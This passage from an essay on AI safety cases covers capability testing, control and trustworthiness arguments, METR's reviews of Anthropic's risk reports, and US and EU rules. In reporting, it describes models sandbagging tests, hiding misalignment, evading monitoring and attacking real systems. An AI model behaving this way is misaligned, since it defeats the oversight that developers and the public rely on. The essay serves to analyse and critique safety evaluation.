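| The developer has accounted for every kind of attack | A list of known kinds, plus monitoring and a plan to withdraw the model if a new kind appears | Harm comes too fast, or the company is reluctant to withdraw its product |
| It has tested the easiest harmful scenarios | Analysis by security experts | Governments keep some attack methods secret |
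| The test tasks predict real ability | Expert opinion and experiments | Testers choose tasks that the model does badly |
| The pass mark matches a real level of skill | Scores from people whose skill is known | Volunteers aren't as motivated as real attackers |
| The model scored below the pass mark | Test results and an independent review | Testers make mistakes in running or reading the test |
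| The testers drew out the model's full ability | Records of prompting, tools and further training | Attackers have better data, or the model underperforms on purpose |

Each scenario combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's example, a technical person with no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The model becomes a concern if it raises this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". Evaluators therefore need to know how well an apprentice does on capture-the-flag tasks using only the internet. They then check whether the model, alone or with a less skilled user, does as well as the apprentice.

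If the model fails the easiest scenarios, the developer infers that it can't manage harder ones. That inference would be safer if the same tasks were hard for models and people. But Astra's results on Irregular's challenges didn't follow the expected order of difficulty, so a model could fail an "easy" scenario and still be dangerous in another.

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as simply true or false, and suggest assigning probabilities as a next step. If a developer is 90% sure of each of the six premises, and they are independent, the chance that all of them hold is

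0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

To be 95% sure of the whole argument, the developer would need to be about 99.1% sure of each of the six premises. In the first case, each premise is fairly convincing, but together they leave a 47% chance that the argument is faulty. That isn't the chance of a disaster, since a model may be harmless even if the argument for its safety is faulty.

Some of the premises are harder to defend now than they were in 2024. One premise in the template was that models of its time were very unlikely to underperform deliberately, and OpenAI's later findings have weakened that assumption. Evaluators are also running out of tasks hard enough to find a model's limits. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's ability. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several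 weeks, but the test results alone could no longer support that conclusion, so it also relied on earlier trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

### When the model can do the harmful thing

Once a model succeeds at the tests, the developer needs a different argument. According to Goemans and colleagues, it can argue that the safeguards will prevent the harm (a control argument) or that the model will consistently behave well even though it could cause harm (a trustworthiness argument).

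Testers check an inability argument by trying to make the model succeed, and their failure reassures the developer. They check a control argument by trying to break the safeguards. That result depends on a system that includes filters, account checks and the staff who respond to alerts, and any part of it can stop working even if the model doesn't change.

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report. The company then retroactively raised its risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons. A capability test at any point in that period would not have revealed the gap.

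Evidence about a model's safeguards needs renewing for as long as the model is in use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that engineers in industries such as Britain's nuclear industry maintain safety cases from the start of development until a system is retired. A report that a company publishes on release day and never updates doesn't meet that standard.

Trustworthiness is harder to test, because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, combines all three kinds of argument in its section on misalignment, meaning models acting on goals their developers didn't intend. It claims that:

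- the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (inability);
- severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely (trustworthiness);
- monitoring and other barriers would probably prevent catastrophic harm from most kinds of misalignment (control).

Using several arguments helps less if they can all fail for the same reason, as these could. The report lists among its limitations that the model may have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes. Such a model might hide its misalignment during tests and also get past the monitoring.

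### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to recent incidents in which its models attacked real systems.

METR's review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared on 20 October. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. METR also thought, based on examples Anthropic had left out of the public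 version, that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR therefore relied mostly on the argument that the model's capabilities were limited, which gets weaker with each more capable model. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, partly because of their limited capabilities. A "low" rating that depends on limited capabilities is a poor guide to the next model's risk, and by August 2026 Anthropic's staff were already making heavy use of an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5.

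For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions during the company's review.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's claims about the risk that AI could speed up its own development faster than people can make it safe. The *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 report didn't adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy, so Anthropic's finding about capability rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR later published an updated review covering changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report (METR (2026)).

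In its August report, Anthropic treated a doubling of the pace of AI progress, from its pace before AI assistance, as the point where this might become a problem. It said its models had not reached that point, but that it was less confident of this than before. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

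METR had extensive access to internal data for this review, so lack of access probably doesn't explain the disagreement. A more likely explanation is that no test directly measures how much AI speeds up a company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that METR's researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore can't check most of the reasons for METR's conclusions.

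### Which result would have changed the decision?

Critics have long complained that developers don't say in their reports which result would have changed their decision. OpenAI, for example, didn't publish the qualifying scores for its 2025 biology ratings. That same year, Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't consistently get users through the key bottlenecks, but the scores it published came from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its biology thresholds but didn't explain what most of them meant.

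Readers couldn't check these conclusions, though they may all have been right. A company that hasn't published its threshold can also change it after seeing the score.

Developers have reasons to avoid fixed pass marks. Tests become too easy, and a flaw in one benchmark could force a bad decision if the pass mark is strict. A company could still publish in advance what result it expects to be decisive and explain any later change.

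Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that missing pass marks are only part of the problem, because companies also don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone can clearly verify or falsify. She therefore thinks plans for outside auditing are premature given the state of the science.

Developers' written policies have similar weaknesses. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best existing policy on every criterion would score 54%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" for major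 actions like pausing development. Some policies had weakened over time without a clear explanation.

Stelling and colleagues rated written commitments, which may differ from what a company does, so the low scores don't show that the companies were managing risk badly. Nuclear power is also a demanding standard for a young field. The ratings are already out of date for some companies, including Anthropic, which had the highest score and has since rewritten its policy.

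Anthropic has answered some of this criticism. Its August report sets out its case on misalignment as eight numbered claims, so reviewers can dispute each one. The company has also changed what outside evaluators can see. For the release of Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) had access to the model for 10 business days and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could edit METR's summary.

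On 15 October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). But it kept the right to redact confidential information, and used that right heavily in November.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that the arrangement still won't work, because METR is too small and too close to AI companies socially, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. The last point is the most serious. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but METR doesn't have their legal powers. The charge that METR isn't independent looks weaker, since METR has repeatedly published findings unwelcome to Anthropic.

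METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment risk than assessments of one model at its release. The break-in at Hugging Face supports this view because an unreleased model carried out most of it.

### What public rules require

By August 2026, the White House had completed a voluntary framework for testing AI models. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reports that it followed an executive order of 2 June and is meant to measure advanced models' offensive hacking ability before release. The government can invite developers to take part but can't compel them.

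The European Union's rules are much more specific about how to test. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage serious risks, and they can show compliance by signing a code of practice. Signatories must define measurable risk levels and include a safety margin. When they test a model, they must elicit its capabilities at least as well as the relevant malicious users could, and try to prevent it from deliberately underperforming. They must also give independent evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards, which makes testing under unrestricted conditions part of normal oversight.

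California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set capability thresholds, test models against them and use the results to choose protections. The framework must also cover risks from using models inside the company. When developers release a new model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the role of any outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks.

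Neither state sets a test score above which a company must withhold a model. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it's legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to write vague commitments, because a promise to "consider" a pause is almost impossible to break. Calvin accuses Anthropic of something similar, saying it wrote a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy, with no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. Amodei has defended that document, too, as necessary for flexibility.
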